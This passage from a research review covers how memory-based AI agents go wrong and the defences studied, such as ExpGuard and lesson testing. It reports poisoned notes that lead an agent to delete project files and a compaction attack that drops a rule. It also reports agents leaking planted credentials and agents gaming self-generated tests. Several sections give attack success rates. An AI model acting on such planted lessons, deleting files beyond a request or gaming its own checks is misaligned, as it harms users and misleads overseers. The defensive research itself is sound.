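An agent can also pick up false experience from outside sources. In an example from *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an unverified note equated routine cleanup with clearing the whole workspace, and the agent turned the note into a general lesson. When a later user asked it to remove only temporary files, it deleted project files as well. An attacker can plant such a note in material the agent reads. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes the opposite attack, which manipulates compaction so that the summary omits a legitimate rule.

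An agent can learn to avoid something harmless. Suppose a server happens to crash while an agent is reading a log folder, and the agent records the folder as dangerous. It never opens the folder again, so it never finds out that the folder was safe. An agent that wrongly records a dangerous folder as safe, by contrast, will keep opening it and might eventually see the harm.

### Harmless experience and dangerous requests

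Zhao and colleagues tested whether lessons drawn only from harmless tasks can make agents less safe. Without changing the models, they gave seven of them a memory of such lessons from either 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks. The table gives the percentage of dangerous test cases in which each agent behaved unsafely, without and with the memory.

| Model | 100 browser tasks | 657 web-agent cases | 269 household tasks |
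|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

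Some of these differences, such as Claude's six extra browser tasks, could be chance, but chance is unlikely to produce a rise in all 21 comparisons. Longer prompts don't explain the rise either. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks reached 51% in a version where the memory kept growing, but was 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

Annotators then read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons explained how to complete tasks, not when to stop. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent write its plan in a valid format, so that part of the rise in unsafe responses reflects greater competence rather than less caution.

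Many of the dangers were also obvious from the request, as when an agent was told to break a window. The study is therefore better evidence about how readily agents comply with dangerous requests than about how well they discover hazards while working.

In a further experiment, the agents also learned from 50 harmful tasks. When the memory recorded only successful completions of those tasks, safety fell further. Adding refusals to the memory made the drop smaller, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. This result is the closest evidence in the four studies for the problem of the harmless log folder, though the experiment didn't test whether an agent that wrongly refused could later correct itself.

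### Risk that grows as memory fills up

Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether an office assistant becomes less safe as it remembers more. Counting violations over time can't show whether memory is the cause, because the assistant's work also changes. Even an assistant without memory accumulated violations as it worked through emails from Enron, an energy company approaching collapse.

The researchers therefore froze the memory after every 200 interactions and tested it with the same 40 messages. They blamed the memory for a violation only if three conditions held:

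- a judge model considered the response unsafe;
- the same assistant gave a safe response without memory;
- they could trace the unsafe content to something it had retrieved.

Researchers compared eight memory designs on real Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 emails each, from a medical practice and a university registrar. In the invented streams, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a short-term memory that favoured recent messages stayed at about 10% to 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, but the trend was similar. The trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the emails, so the main cause was probably the amount of stored material.

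These rates don't describe everyday use, because the test messages had already caused violations in a pilot run. The judge also overcounted, and a human audit found that only 81 of the 161 violations it attributed to memory were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise all the rates equally and so can't create a trend. That isn't certain, because one common error was counting it as a leak when the assistant sent people their own records, which could happen more often as the memory holds more records.

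A second experiment, which did not use the judge, ran on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer and keep notes in ordinary files. The researchers hid recognisable fake credentials in the computer's files and checked whether they appeared in the agent's responses, new files or logs. In one case, an agent wrote itself a note about running a health check and later exposed the credentials by following it.

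The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Exposures rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw mean two and six tasks. No agent pointed out the danger in any run. The extra notes may have diluted the safety instructions, or made handling credentials seem routine.

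### Whether agents can correct misleading memories

Xie and colleagues tested agents whose memories already contained errors. Their benchmark has 108 cases that ask for advice on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 that involve using tools. Each memory mixes correct entries with misleading ones, which may leave out a caveat or generalise from one success. Each case has three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answers go into its memory along the way. In half the conditions, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution.

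The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in the third round, averaged over nine models. Each pair shows the figure without the biased user, followed by the figure with that user.

| Defence | Advice | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 → 85.5 | 84.3 → 90.1 |
| Safety prompt | 54.5 → 69.6 | 83.4 → 87.0 |
| Correction tool | 35.4 → 49.9 | 75.7 → 81.9 |

The correction tool let agents rewrite a misleading memory before responding. It helped much more with advice than with tool use, but agents could also search the web in the advice cases, so some of the benefit may have come from the search. Agents also became worse at identifying misleading memories in later rounds.

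The misleading memories did a lot of harm in one test but had no visible effect in another. In the first round of advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 27.3% of cases without memory and 67.0% with it. In the third round of tool use, Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 89.2% of cases both with and without memory.

Qwen3-32B's rate in the tool cases also rose from 78.3% to 89.2% over the three rounds without memory, so the later cases were probably harder. A rise between rounds is therefore poor evidence that errors accumulate. Comparing the same round with and without the biased user is fairer, and shows that the user's feedback added about 10 percentage points for advice and 6 for tool use.

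### Estimating the risk just before reuse

ExpGuard checks a lesson when an agent retrieves it for a particular task. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of replays. They restored a task to the point just before the agent would read the lesson, then ran it once with the original lesson and once with a neutral version that gave no directions. Each pair produced two labels:

- attack risk is 1 if an attack succeeded with the original lesson but not with the neutral one;
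- task-failure risk is 1 if the legitimate task failed with the original lesson but succeeded with the neutral one.

From these labels, a neural network learned to estimate both risks using the lesson's text, its origin and the events of the current task. ExpGuard uses the higher estimate:

r = max(p_attack, p_task)

If r reaches a threshold γ, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard scores it again. If the lesson is still too risky after a limited number of attempts, ExpGuard withholds it.

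Attack risk and task-failure risk should be estimated separately because a lesson can ruin a task without helping an attacker. Removing the task-failure estimate hurt ExpGuard's ranking of risky lessons more than removing the attack estimate did. But some accidents are neither attacks nor task failures. For example, a lesson might lead an agent to delete an unrelated backup while completing its task, and the task may still count as a success.

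At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless lessons, ExpGuard detected 69% to 76% of risky ones. Only about 7% to 16% of the lessons were risky, so between two-fifths and two-thirds of the flagged lessons would have been harmless. Rewriting flagged lessons is therefore better than deleting them.

The live tests covered three kinds of attack on three collections of tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 45% to 72% of runs, and agents completed 19% to 44% of their legitimate tasks. With ExpGuard, attacks succeeded in 9% to 27% of runs, and agents completed 60% to 71% of those tasks. Its checks added about 10 seconds per task. Every live test involved an attacker, so it is less certain how well ExpGuard would catch honest mistakes.

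### Comparing the remedies

Recording where a lesson came from helps a system judge whether the lesson applies. When Chen and colleagues scrambled the links between lessons and past events, ExpGuard's ranking score, which had been between 0.64 and 0.71, fell by about 0.05. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It caught at least 97% of the violations in both invented streams, but roughly half or more of its warnings were false.

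Another option is to require repeated evidence, as LiSA does, but this is weak against risky shortcuts that happen to work. If deleting a folder without a backup causes damage one time in ten, five deletions in a row will cause no damage 59% of the time. An attacker can also plant the same false lesson several times.

Requiring repeated evidence for a rule may also slow the correction of old rules. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated trading. On familiar tasks, agents that drew rules from single cases did worse than non-learning agents, while agents that required support from several cases did about as well as non-learning agents. After the market changed, the single-case agents appeared to adapt better, but no method's adaptation was statistically significant.

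Testing a lesson before adopting it has the clearest measured benefit. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply each candidate lesson temporarily and test it on three groups of tasks. By default, these are eight tasks where the lesson should help, 16 similar-looking tasks where it might do harm, and 16 tasks the agent can already solve. The agent adopts the lesson only if it helps on the first group, fails on at most 5% of the second and does almost no damage on the third.

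Without the tests for harm in similar-looking tasks, 10.6% of adopted lessons were harmful, up from 3.6%. These results mostly concern task performance, not accidents. Small tests are also weak evidence about rare harm, because a lesson that fails in one case in 100 has an 85% chance of passing all 16 tests.

*GRASP* (2026) similarly limits how many previously solved tasks a new skill may break. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) keeps tests with each skill, and every later edit must pass them. Both approaches depend on good tests. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), a study of agents that write scripts for chip-design software, warns that an agent can game tests it generates itself and calls for an outside check based on the correct results.

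Designers can also make old lessons expire. The violation rate stayed flat with the short-term memory, which suggests that expiry would help, but none of the four main studies compared the same safety rules with and without an expiry date. Like fading old counts, expiry could remove a true warning about a rare hazard. Tang and colleagues instead stop using a lesson after it has caused too many failures, which can preserve old lessons that still work.

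The last remedy is to keep some rules where the agent can't edit them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes storing users' constraints separately from the summary of the task. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) uses weaker protection, with a second model rejecting edits that delete or weaken useful rules without a good reason. No controlled test seems to have measured how many accidents locked rules prevent. Because the agent can't change a locked rule, a person has to correct it if it is wrong.

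### The cost of strict admission

A strict test keeps out false lessons but also rejects or delays true ones. Lin and colleagues' safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of cases in which the agent missed a better update from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by better predicting which ones would help on new tasks, although average performance still improved.

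ExpGuard's threshold, γ, has a similar effect. With γ at 0, ExpGuard withheld every lesson, so no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks. With γ at 0.99, attacks succeeded in 57% to 69% of runs. Agents completed the most tasks, 64% to 67%, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.09, but 13% to 19% of attacks still succeeded in that range.

If a hazard causes an accident once in every 50 runs, collecting the five supporting cases that LiSA requires would take about 250 runs.

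A team could shorten the wait by adopting a provisional warning after the first accident, so the agent asks for confirmation before it repeats the action. If people approve the action many times and no harm follows, the team has evidence for removing the warning.
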